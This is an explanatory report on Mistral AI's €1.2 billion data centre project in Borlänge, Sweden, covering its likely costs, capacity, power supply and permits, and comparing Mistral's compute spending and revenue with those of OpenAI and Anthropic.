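# Mistral's €1.2 billion Swedish data centre and the scale of US AI infrastructure spending

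## Who is Mistral, and why does an AI developer need data centres?

Mistral AI is a French company that builds large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, and sells them mainly to businesses and governments. On 11 February 2026 it announced a long-term investment of €1.2 billion in a data centre at Borlänge, in central Sweden, with the Swedish operator EcoDataCenter. The site should open in 2027 and will be Mistral's first AI infrastructure outside France, according to EcoDataCenter (2026). The investment was worth about $1.42 billion, according to Capacity's *Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter launch Sweden AI data centre project* (2026).

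The €1.2 billion is a lot of money for Mistral, but it would be a minor item for the American companies it competes with. On the day of the announcement, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times that revenue was running at a yearly rate "north of $400 million", up from $20 million a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. One day later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and by May that figure had passed $47 billion, according to Willison's (2026) tally. *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, by Landauro and Howcroft, reports that investors valued Mistral at about $24 billion in September 2026, compared with $852 billion for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and $965 billion for Anthropic.

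### The company and its customers

Mensch founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample, now its chief science officer, and Timothée Lacroix, its chief technology officer. Mensch came from Google's DeepMind laboratory and the other two from Meta (Fortune, 2025). They had known each other since university. *Mistral AI* (Burton and Maini, 2025), a profile written for investors, traces the company to conversations in 2021, when the three grew frustrated that AI developers were closing off their models. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its parameters, the seven billion numbers that determine how it responds, and run it on their own machines. But by September 2025, most of the freely licensed models were the smaller ones, and businesses had to pay for a commercial licence to use the larger ones (Burton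 and Maini, 2025).

Mensch said in a February 2024 interview that Mistral also wanted to be "the most capital-efficient company in the world of AI." Two years later, the company was borrowing and raising money to fill data centres with chips.

In February 2026 Mistral had more than 100 large customers, including the chip-equipment maker ASML, the oil company TotalEnergies and the bank HSBC, as well as partnerships with the governments of France, Germany, Luxembourg, Greece and Estonia. About 60% of its revenue came from Europe, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. Most of these customers run Mistral's models in their own data centres or cloud accounts rather than on Mistral's computers, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). But Mistral still needs a great deal of computing power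 to make the models before it can ship them.

### What the machines do

Developers train a language model with a program that feeds it text, compares its prediction of each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with seven billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would need about 4 × 10²² operations. One Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, would need more than three years to do this at a realistic efficiency, while a thousand working together would need a little over a day. The most capable models have far more parameters and are trained on far more text, and the computation required grows in proportion to both.

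Running the finished model for users is called inference. By the same kind of estimate, each token of output takes about two operations per parameter, which is tiny next to training. But every question requires more computation, so the total grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. Mistral's early work on efficiency aimed partly to reduce this computation. Its Mixtral 8x7B model, released in December 2023, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them for each token, so running it takes about as much computation as running a 13-billion-parameter model, as Burton and Maini explain.

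Training and inference both consist almost entirely of multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor works through a few complicated tasks at a time, while a GPU, a chip originally designed for computer graphics, performs thousands of simple multiplications at once. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that AI developers use. An idle GPU costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one, so developers have a reason to run training and inference on the same machines. According to The Decoder, Mistral plans to use its chips for customers' work by day and to train new models at night.

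The industry measures data centres in megawatts, the electrical power they can draw, because power limits how much computing equipment a building can hold. The grid connection caps the supply, and the building must remove the heat that chips make from the electricity they use. insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025) reported a March 2025 plan to put 18,000 GPUs for Mistral into a 40 MW facility south of Paris. That is about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, or roughly the draw of an electric kettle running continuously. The Swedish project is for 23 MW, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* (2026). Mistral's stated goal for 2030 is 1 gigawatt across the EU, more than forty times as much.

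Megawatts measure a data centre's electrical power and only indirectly its computing capacity. Newer chips do more work with the same power, and NVIDIA markets its Blackwell generation on that basis. Two 40 MW sites fitted out three years apart can therefore differ widely in what AI models they can train.

### Renting, colocating or owning

The simplest way to get GPUs is to rent them by the hour from a cloud company. The developer pays little or nothing up front and can start within days if the provider has chips to spare. Large users, however, usually sign contracts of a year or more to be sure of supply. The provider earns a margin on every hour and decides which chips to buy, where to put them and who gets them when they run short.

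Mistral started this way, signing its first contract for H100s in 2023 with CoreWeave, an American cloud company that specialises in AI. It later used two newer generations of Nvidia chips there. In CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds*, Lacroix credits CoreWeave's infrastructure for all of Mistral's model training and estimates that Mistral would have lost at least a few months without it. The piece is a supplier's advertisement, so its praise needs some discounting, but it shows how completely a young developer can depend on one cloud provider.

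Under colocation, a developer puts its own or leased chips into another company's building and pays that company for space, power and cooling. The developer is responsible for the chips, which are the expensive part. In March 2026 seven banks lent $830 million for 13,800 GPUs that Mistral was installing at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised them. The loan alone comes to about $60,000 per GPU, including installation and upkeep. Leasing the chips would spread that cost over several years. Either way, the developer chooses the hardware, decides who may use it and can sell what it does not need.

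A company that owns the whole site must also pay for land, construction, cooling plant and a grid connection, and wait years before the first chip runs. It can expand when it likes and pays no rent. But it bears the full loss if demand fails to appear, so this route suits companies with large, steady profits from other business.

Mistral relies on colocation at its two best-documented data centre sites, though news reports often speak as if it owned its data centres. Eclairion, a French operator, owns the site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and Mistral is a tenant there, according to Data Center Map's *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel*. In Borlänge, EcoDataCenter will design, build and run the facility, and Mistral will lease capacity in it, according to BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026).

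### From tenant to cloud company

Mistral began to move away from pure renting in February 2025, when Eclairion agreed to host a training cluster for it over several years. Fluidstack, a cloud company based in London, was to deliver the 18,000 GPUs, so the arrangement was still somewhat like renting. Mistral then decided to become a cloud provider itself, under the name Mistral Compute.

According to Mistral AI's published timeline, management approved the idea in April 2025 and began buying equipment. The company publicly announced Mistral Compute in June and received its first racks of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200s in July. The newer GB300s arrived in December, while an early version of the software was running on the GB200s. By February 2026 the GB200s were doing production work and the Swedish project was under way, and the first outside customers joined in March. Mistral advertises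 this as going from zero to a cloud in under a year. The dates support that claim, but the timeline starts two months after Eclairion agreed to host the cluster.

Mistral announced in June 2025 that it would sell access to the working computing platform it had built for its own needs. Its reasons were that GPUs were "expensive and scarce" and the software for managing them was patchy, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025). Customers could choose anything from bare servers to a fully managed service. Launch partners included BNP Paribas, Orange, the French railway SNCF and the defence group Thales. The plan makes reasonable commercial sense, because a chip that also earns money from customers is easier to pay for than one that only trains Mistral's next model.

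The case for data centres is also political. Many European companies and governments want AI sovereignty, meaning control over the models, data and computing power they depend on, and Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral offers all of it "fully independent from U.S. players". That claim is too strong. Mistral can decide who operates the machines and which country's law applies to them, which may matter most to a ministry or a bank. But every GPU that Mistral lists for the service comes from Nvidia, an American company that is also a Mistral shareholder, and in February 2026, The Decoder noted, some of Mistral's services still ran on the big American cloud providers' servers.

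### Reading the money figures

Announcements about AI companies mix several kinds of figure, and most of the misleading comparisons come from setting one kind against another.

Mensch's $400 million is a revenue run rate, which is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mistral therefore took in about $33 million that month, but its revenue over the previous year was much lower than $400 million because the company was growing so fast. If its run rate had grown steadily from $20 million to $400 million over twelve months, or by about 28% a month, its revenue for those months would have totalled about $143 million, little more than a third of the final run rate. As a forecast of the following year's revenue, the run rate will be too low if growth continues and too high if a big customer leaves.

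One unusual month can also distort the run rate. Willison repeats a consultant's story about a client that spent $500 million on Claude in a month because it had set no usage limits, and points out that multiplying that by twelve adds $6 billion to the run rate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cautions that accounting rules do not define run rate and that companies calculate it in different ways.

Capital expenditure is the money a company spends in a given period on things that last, such as chips and buildings. Operating cost is what it spends on running the business, such as electricity, rent, salaries and cloud bills. The same computing power can fall under either heading, depending on whether the company buys or rents it. A developer that buys GPUs for $100 million reports capital expenditure of $100 million, then spreads the cost over the chips' useful life as depreciation, at $20 million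 a year if they last five years. A developer that rents identical GPUs reports no capital expenditure, only a larger operating cost. Comparing the capital expenditure of a company that buys with that of one that rents therefore reveals very little about how much computing power each has.

A commitment is a promise to spend over several years, often with conditions attached. Anthropic's commitments show how far such promises can exceed the money a company has spent. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of that on hand. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated $441 billion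 from the same filing, presumably because he counted different contracts. Whichever total is right, Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes this money to its suppliers while its own customers can leave at any time.

The €4 billion reported for Mistral's data centres is a total for several years, not one year's spending. In September 2026, Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record 3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* reported that the company was "already spending €4 billion" on data centres. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* describes the same €4 billion as a programme across France and Sweden with capacity targets for 2027 and 2030.

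The €1.2 billion for Sweden is also a commitment. It equals about three and a half years of revenue at the February 2026 run rate. That ratio is a poor measure of the burden on Mistral, because the two companies announced no schedule for the spending and the run rate is based on a single month's revenue from a business that had grown twentyfold in a year. A fair test would compare what Mistral must pay in a given year with what it earns that year.

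## What does the €1.2 billion in Sweden pay for?

The money most likely pays for Nvidia chips and several years' use of a building owned by EcoDataCenter. The two companies have published no breakdown, so this is an inference. They have not said how much each contributes, over how many years, what rent Mistral pays or whether the total includes the chips. But the size of the site, its ownership and the going price of AI data centres rule out some possibilities for what the money covers.

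### The announcement and its coverage

In its press release, EcoDataCenter described the €1.2 billion as a long-term investment in Swedish digital infrastructure, under a partnership with Mistral. Mistral would install the computing equipment and use it to develop and run its next models. It would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, the generation after the Blackwell chips it uses in France.

Journalists then differed on who would invest the money and what it would buy. Landauro, reporting for Reuters, wrote that Mistral would invest the €1.2 billion in new data centres. Tech.eu also attributed the whole sum to Mistral, but described the Swedish facility as only part of what it would buy. The trade site Data Center Dynamics, in a report republished by BeBeez, attributed the investment to both companies and added that Mistral would lease the capacity. If both companies contribute, Mistral's share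 is smaller than €1.2 billion, and if the sum covers more than this facility, the cost per megawatt is lower than the full sum implies.

The press release also left out the capacity. Mensch, speaking at a conference in Sweden the same day, called the 23 MW facility "quite significant". According to *EcoDataCenter*, in the industry directory Baxtel, the first two buildings at Borlänge will have 24 MW of IT capacity, of which Mistral has leased 23 MW. IT capacity is the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads.

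### Who pays for the building

EcoDataCenter owns the buildings, according to Baxtel. Its subsidiary EcoDC Borlänge AB owns the land, according to Borlänge municipality's draft zoning plan for part of the site, *Detaljplan för del av Kvarnsveden 3:392*. EcoDataCenter also hires the contractors, including Bravida, a Swedish installation company with a contract worth about SEK 200 million for electricity supply, power and lighting in two data centres there.

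The operator, EcoDataCenter, also has its own funding. The law firm White & Case advised it on €600 million of debt financing for its expansion, and names the Swedish fund manager Areim as its owner. EcoDataCenter began in 2015 as a joint venture between a data centre operator and the local energy company in Falun, about 20 km from Borlänge. Areim bought a majority stake in 2018. In April 2025 EcoDataCenter sold two sites in Stockholm and one in Piteå as it shifted to very large data centres for a few big customers. One is CoreWeave, which also rents GPUs to Mistral.

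Under a lease of this kind, the operator pays for construction up front and recovers the cost through the rent. The €1.2 billion could therefore include the building as either EcoDataCenter's construction cost or Mistral's future rent. Either could be described as "investment" in a press release, but Mistral would pay only the rent. As a colocation tenant, Mistral will probably also have to supply its own chips, as it did in France with its $830 million loan.

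### What the sum could buy

If the whole €1.2 billion ($1.42 billion) went on chips, it would buy about 23,600 GPUs at the roughly $60,000 per GPU that the French loan works out at. Mistral's original plan for Bruyères-le-Châtel allowed about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, so that many would need about 52 MW, more than twice the 23 MW Mistral has leased in Borlänge. On the same allowance, 23 MW would hold a little over 10,000 GPUs, costing about $630 million, less than half of the announced sum. Vera Rubin chips each draw more power than Blackwell ones, so the real number is likely to be lower, and each chip will probably cost more.

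If the €1.2 billion ($1.42 billion) covers a complete data centre, including chips, building, power equipment and cooling, the capacity it buys depends on the cost per gigawatt. Published estimates of that cost vary widely. At $38 billion per gigawatt, which is towards the low end, the money would buy about 37 MW. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a higher range of $50 billion to $60 billion on a call with analysts in August 2025, at which it would buy between 24 and 28 MW. He put Nvidia's own share at about $35 billion per gigawatt, which would leave $15 billion to $25 billion for the land, the building, power, cooling and other suppliers' equipment.

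| Assumed cost per gigawatt | Capacity that $1.42 billion would buy |
|---|---|
| $38 billion | 37 MW |
| $50 billion | 28 MW |
| $60 billion | 24 MW |

Mistral's actual 23 MW is close to the figure in the bottom row. Dividing €1.2 billion by 23 MW gives about €52 million ($62 million) per megawatt, slightly above the top of Huang's range. Part of the gap between the low estimate and the Swedish figure may come from how each counts megawatts. A megawatt of IT capacity costs more than a megawatt of total site power, because some of the site's power goes to cooling.

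This comparison makes it very likely that the €1.2 billion includes the chips. At Huang's prices, everything except Nvidia's equipment would cost at most about $575 million for 23 MW, well under half of the total. The Nvidia equipment would cost about $805 million (€680 million). This conclusion would be wrong only if the €1.2 billion also covered later buildings that neither company has described.

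Local contracts show the scale of the smaller items. Bravida's SEK 200 million contract was worth about €18 million at spring 2026 exchange rates, or less than €1 million per megawatt. According to Baxtel, EcoDataCenter paid SEK 400 million for its first 20 hectares and agreed to pay SEK 200 million for about 20 more. The land comes to about €55 million in total, for a campus that could grow to many times the size of Mistral's share.

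A lease could lead to about the same total as a purchase. Assuming, for illustration, a rent of €1.5 million per megawatt per year and an electricity price of €50 per megawatt-hour, Mistral would pay about €345 million in rent and €100 million for electricity over ten years. With €680 million of Nvidia equipment, the total would be a little over €1.1 billion. The size of the sum therefore doesn't show whether it includes EcoDataCenter's construction costs or Mistral's rent. If it includes the construction costs, Mistral's own initial spending could be closer to €700 million than €1.2 billion, with rent due each year after that.

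### Why Borlänge?

Mensch said Mistral chose Sweden for its low-carbon electricity. He said Mistral works with many European companies and that sustainability is a big concern for them. On its page about the site, EcoDataCenter promises 100% renewable electricity from local hydropower and wind, and "highly competitive energy costs".

The price of electricity is probably the weaker attraction. A 23 MW computing load running all year would use about 200,000 megawatt-hours, so a saving of €10 on each would be worth about €2 million a year, which is useful but small beside €1.2 billion. Swedish prices are also not reliably low. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Call for power* describes them as relatively low on average, with sharp regional and seasonal peaks that often come when households most need heating.

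Access to the grid matters more, since a developer without a connection cannot run its chips at any price. EcoDataCenter's campus stands on the site of the Kvarnsveden paper mill, which already had industrial power lines. The battery maker Northvolt later owned the site and sold it in 2024 to a municipally owned company, and EcoDataCenter bought its first plot there the same year. Data Center Dynamics' *EcoDataCenter plans 240MW campus in Borlänge, Sweden* reported at least 240 MW at the time of the purchase, while the local utility, Borlänge Energi, gave a figure of up to 360 MW. When construction began, EcoDataCenter (2025) promised access to 250 MW at launch and up to 600 MW eventually.

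Those figures describe the power the campus may be able to draw, which is far more than the computing capacity under construction. Mistral's 23 MW is less than a tenth of the 250 MW. EcoDataCenter could therefore offer Mistral much more, though no published agreement reserves that extra capacity for it.

The power supply is also dependable. The regional grid was down for a total of 2.78 hours over ten years, or about 17 minutes a year, according to the municipality's plan. The site will still have backup generators, because even a short power cut can interrupt a training run spread across thousands of chips.

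Cooling costs less in a cold climate because outside air carries away heat for much of the year, and EcoDataCenter also lists cooling from the river Dalälven among the site's advantages. The company wants to connect the campus to Borlänge Energi's heating plants so that the town can use the waste heat. An 80 MW data centre in nearby Falun already sends its heat to the local district heating network and to a plant that dries wood pellets, according to EconoTimes' *Sweden's Falun Data Center Reuses Computing Heat for District Heating*.

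A noise study for the full campus predicted 44 decibels at the nearest home at night, above the guideline of 40, with the cooling equipment as the main source. The municipality expects quieter machines, noise screens and a different layout to bring the level down to the guideline. SEI also reports that some researchers call the spread of data centres "digital colonialism", arguing that they take land and electricity without proper democratic process and with little local benefit.

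### Progress by the end of 2026

Mistral's buildings have the permits they need. Nacka tingsrätt's *Kungörelse* (2025), the environmental court's public notice, shows that EcoDC Borlänge had applied by March 2025 for a permit for the data centres and their backup generators. According to Baxtel, the court granted the permit before work started on 24 September 2025. The municipality's 2026 plan mentions building permits for the northern part of the site and three data halls that were under construction or about to be. That fits Baxtel's account of two buildings due in 2027 and a third in early 2028.

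The timetable has slipped slightly. When construction began, EcoDataCenter expected to complete the first data centre in early 2027. It now gives mid-2027 for the first phase, and Bravida expects to finish its electrical work in the two buildings around then. Both dates still fit the promise to open in 2027, but Mistral must also install and test the chips, so full operation could easily come late in the year.

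Borlänge Energi is building two substations beside the data halls to bring the grid's 145-kilovolt supply down to 10 kilovolts, according to Baxtel. The Nordic Investment Bank's *Municipality of Borlänge* (2026) describes a credit facility of SEK 250 million, which the municipality will pass on to Borlänge Energi to improve its electricity, drinking water and wastewater networks. These networks serve the whole town, so the facility should not be counted in the cost of Mistral's project.

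EcoDataCenter has meanwhile gone ahead with the next stage. In July, Bravida won a SEK 650 million contract for cooling systems as well as electricity in the third building, with completion due in the first quarter of 2028 (Bravida, 2026). The two companies planned to recruit about 150 people to the site during the autumn.

The campus as a whole needs further approval. In April 2026 the Swedish weather agency, SMHI, responded to a consultation on a new environmental permit (*Yttrande över Avgränsnings- och Sevesosamråd*, 2026). The municipality's zoning plan was also still at the consultation stage. The noise calculations behind the plan cover thirteen buildings, while EcoDataCenter's earlier drawings show nine. A delay to these approvals would limit how far Mistral could expand in Borlänge, but should not hold up its first 23 MW.

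Nvidia's production schedule looks compatible with a 2027 opening. In 2026 Nvidia announced that Vera Rubin was moving into full production and that Mistral Compute and Microsoft's European infrastructure would use tens of thousands of the GPUs. It did not say how many each company or site would receive, so the number going to Borlänge is unknown.

### Borlänge among Mistral's sites

Borlänge will be the second-largest of the three data centre sites for which Mistral's capacity is reasonably clear, after Bruyères-le-Châtel (about 40 MW). In May 2026 Mistral announced another 10 MW at Les Ulis, also south of Paris, for the second half of the year, according to RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026). A few days later Alsop (2026), in *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*, reported that the data centre company Digital Realty would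 host a 10 MW Mistral cluster at its Paris South campus. The matching size, timing and area suggest that these are the same project, so the table lists it once.

| Site | Operator | Mistral's capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | Eclairion | about 40 MW | operating |
| Les Ulis, France | probably Digital Realty | 10 MW | due in the second half of 2026 |
| Borlänge, Sweden | EcoDataCenter | 23 MW | under construction, due in 2027 |
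| **Total** | | **about 73 MW** | |

eNCA's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* described Mistral's Swedish data centre as under construction and reported one operational site, outside Paris. Two months earlier, RTÉ had prematurely listed Sweden among Mistral's "existing facilities".

The total could be higher. BeBeez mentions a 40 MW cluster that Mistral is developing with Scaleway, a French cloud provider, and lists the work with Eclairion separately. This may be a second 40 MW or a confused account of the first. Mistral is also a partner in Campus AI, a planned 1.4 GW development near Paris, with the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the Emirati investment company MGX and NVIDIA. The partners have not made clear how much of that capacity would be Mistral's, so adding all 1.4 GW to the table would be misleading.

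Mistral aims to have 200 MW of capacity by the end of 2027 and 1 GW by 2030. With 73 MW identified, it needs another 127 MW in about a year to meet the first target. That is more than five times its share of Borlänge. The third building in Borlänge will not be ready until early 2028, too late to count towards that target. Most of the missing capacity would therefore have to come from sites that already have power and buildings, or from projects that Mistral has yet to announce.

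The Swedish project accounts for 30% of Mistral's €4 billion data centre programme and about 12% of its 200 MW target. At €52 million per megawatt, €4 billion would pay for about 77 MW, which is close to the total in the table but well below the target.

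## How does it compare with what OpenAI and Anthropic spend?

Anthropic must pay its suppliers about $70.7 billion, mostly for computing power, in the twelve months from October 2026. That is about fifty times the value of Mistral's whole Swedish project, which will take years. The companies' spending is much closer relative to revenue. If Mistral meets its revenue target, it and Anthropic will spend similar amounts per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI plans to spend more than twice as much per dollar.

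In absolute terms, Anthropic's spending can be 30 times Mistral's or more than 600 times, depending on the figures used.

### The three companies side by side

The table gives the latest figures alongside those for February 2026 or the nearest available date. It shows Mistral's commitments in dollars, converted at the February rate of about $1.18 to the euro.

| | Mistral | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
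| **February 2026 or nearest date** | | | |
| Revenue run rate | $0.4 billion | about $23 billion | $14 billion |
| Yearly spending on computing power | not published | at most $51 billion | at most $13 billion |
| Multi-year plan | $1.42 billion (Sweden only) | about $600 billion by 2030 | $50 billion (own US data centres only) |
| Capacity | 63 MW in use or planned | 1.9 GW in use | more than 1 GW due in 2026 |
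| Most recent funding | €1.7 billion | $122 billion | $30 billion |
| Valuation | about $14 billion | $852 billion | $380 billion |
| **Latest** | | | |
| Revenue run rate | $1 billion (year-end target) | about $50 billion | about $81 billion |
| Yearly spending on computing power | $1 billion to $2.4 billion (estimate) | $120 billion (average under its plan) | $70.7 billion (due in the year to September 2027) |
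| Multi-year plan | $4.7 billion | about $600 billion by 2030 | $900.9 billion by 2045 |
| Capacity | 73 MW in use or planned | no comparable figure | up to 8.5 GW contracted |
| Most recent funding | €3 billion | new round under way | $81.3 billion |
| Valuation | $24 billion | $1.25 trillion (sought) | $1.3 trillion |

OpenAI's first run rate, about $23 billion, is an estimate that multiplies its revenue for the first quarter of 2026 by four. The Information reported that revenue as roughly $5.7 billion, as Augment noted. Anthropic later disclosed about $4.7 billion for the same quarter, so the gap between the two companies was smaller than the gap between $23 billion and $14 billion. Anthropic's $14 billion figure dates from mid-February, and its sales rose quickly in the following weeks.

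Anthropic then overtook OpenAI, with revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Mistral's $1 billion is only a target, which The Decoder reported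 in February.

Accounting explains part of Anthropic's lead. When a customer buys an AI model through a cloud provider, the provider usually keeps part of the price. A developer that reports gross revenue counts the full price and treats the provider's share as a cost, while one that reports net revenue counts only what it receives. If the provider keeps 20% of a $100 sale, the developer's revenue is $100 gross or $80 net. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic's gross method inflates its figures relative to companies that report net. But even if Anthropic made every sale through a cloud provider at that commission, its net run rate would still be about $65 billion, well above OpenAI's.

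The yearly spending figures for early 2026 are also calculations. OpenAI's operating loss in the first quarter was about 122% of its revenue, so its total costs were about $12.7 billion, or $51 billion a year, which is the upper limit for its spending on computing power. Anthropic earned 67 cents for each dollar it spent on infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tully. Its revenue run rate at the end of the year was about $9 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. Together, these figures imply computing costs of at most $13 billion a year. By the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending $5.6 billion a quarter on computing power and earning about two dollars for each dollar spent.

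Mistral's yearly figure is the roughest, because the company has published no yearly schedule for its €4 billion (about $4.7 billion) data centre programme. Spread evenly from 2026 to 2030, the spending would be a little under $1 billion a year. If Mistral spends it all by the end of 2027, it would be about $2.4 billion a year. Both figures leave out whatever Mistral still pays to rent GPUs from cloud companies.

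The capacity figures measure different things. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of computing capacity in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Anthropic's 8.5 GW is the most that its suppliers have agreed to provide, and much of it does not exist yet. Amazon is to supply up to 5 GW, and Google and Broadcom, an American chip designer, about 3.5 GW between 2027 and 2031, according to Inter Capital. Mistral's 73 MW includes the Swedish site, which has not opened yet.

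Anthropic was valued at $1.3 trillion on 19 November, its first day on the stock market, when its shares closed at $97 (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). A day earlier, CNBC had valued the company at more than $1.4 trillion, even though the share price was lower, at $83, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. The higher figure presumably counts shares that employees and others are entitled to but do not yet hold.

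### What the multi-year plans contain

In late 2025 OpenAI spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion for computing power over about eight years. By February 2026 its reported plan was to spend roughly $600 billion over about five years, to 2030. The yearly average fell by a little under a third, from $175 billion to $120 billion, although the total fell by more than half.

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, the company that was to supply the GPUs for Mistral's first French cluster. A year later, Anthropic's total commitments had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

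Early coverage of Anthropic's stock market filing gave lower totals, because Anthropic had left the overall figure blank and reporters had to add up the contracts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted between $542 billion and $567 billion. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts and calculated that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of it, which gives his figure of $441 billion. Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later.

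Some of this money is much more firmly committed than the rest. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Under its first contract with Elon Musk's SpaceX, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use the Colossus data centres, but either side could leave with 90 days' notice. By October, further deals had raised the possible total with SpaceX to $120.5 billion.

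The yearly payments will also grow. After the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months, about $381 billion remains for the three and a quarter years to the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. That is close to OpenAI's planned average of $120 billion. Later this decade, each company therefore expects to spend about as much on computing power every four or five days as Mistral and EcoDataCenter have announced for Borlänge.

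### How the gap changes with the measure

Anthropic's $900.9 billion covers everything it has promised to buy, including capacity for the 2040s, while the $1.42 billion for Sweden covers only one of Mistral's projects. The ratio of 634 to one is therefore a bad comparison of the two companies' spending.

Using Mistral's whole €4 billion programme instead reduces the gap to about 190 to one. Counting only the costs Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030, the last year for which Mistral has given a capacity target, halves it to about 95 to one. Comparing a single year's spending narrows it to between 30 and 75 to one, depending on how quickly Mistral spends. That range is the most useful of these figures. The gap is still very large, but in line with the difference in revenue, which would be about 80 to one if Mistral's revenue reached $1 billion.

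Even the yearly comparison is imperfect. Anthropic's $70.7 billion is mostly rent, which covers the supplier's electricity, staff and profit as well as the chips. Mistral's figure is mainly for equipment it will use for several years. If Mistral rented everything, its yearly cost would be somewhat higher and the gap somewhat smaller.

The €1.2 billion for the Swedish data centre is about 3.5 times Mistral's February run rate. The same ratio for OpenAI and Anthropic varies widely depending on the plan and the date.

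| Multiple of revenue run rate | Mistral | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: announced plan | 3.5 | 26 | 3.6 |
| February: one year's spending | 0.7 | at most 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Latest: whole multi-year plan | 4.7 | 12 | 11 |
| Latest: one year's spending | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

The first row shows that Anthropic's $50 billion plan for its own data centres was about as large relative to revenue as Mistral's Swedish project. Neither figure covers all of the company's data centre spending, since Anthropic was also renting from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Mistral was also paying for its French site. OpenAI's figure of 26 covers its whole plan, so it is not directly comparable with the other two.

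The second row shows a year's spending divided by a year's revenue at the February rate. Mistral's 0.7 is based on the assumption that the company spreads the Swedish sum over five years, roughly the useful life of the chips, and again leaves out France. Anthropic's 1.5 comes from the last quarter of 2025, when it spent more on computing power than it earned.

Mistral's results in the last two rows depend on a run rate of $1 billion. At February's $0.4 billion, the whole programme would be about 12 times the run rate and one year's spending 2.4 times, both about the same as OpenAI's ratios. Anthropic's position has improved since February mainly because its run rate is nearly six times what it was then. Its commitments have also grown, but most of the payments are due later.

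Judged by the relative figures, which better show whether a company can pay its bills, the Swedish project is not reckless by industry standards, and OpenAI is taking the biggest risk of the three. But the absolute figures matter more for what a company can build, because a training run that needs a billion dollars' worth of computing costs roughly the same whoever pays for it. Anthropic could afford far more such runs than Mistral could.

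### How Anthropic pays

Anthropic pays for its current computing power mostly out of revenue. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, while its capital expenditure was only $482 million, according to Tully. The Swedish project is worth nearly three times that capital expenditure, which is small because Anthropic's suppliers buy most of the chips and buildings and charge it rent.

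Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts in the third quarter, slightly more than the cost of Mistral's entire data centre programme. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the change mainly to the short-term contracts, which had significantly higher prices than its multi-year ones, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

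Anthropic's reserves come from investors. It had raised $141 billion before its shares began trading, and the listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Milwaukee Sun reported that a group of companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD had agreed to invest $26 billion at the listing. All four supply Anthropic with chips or computing power.

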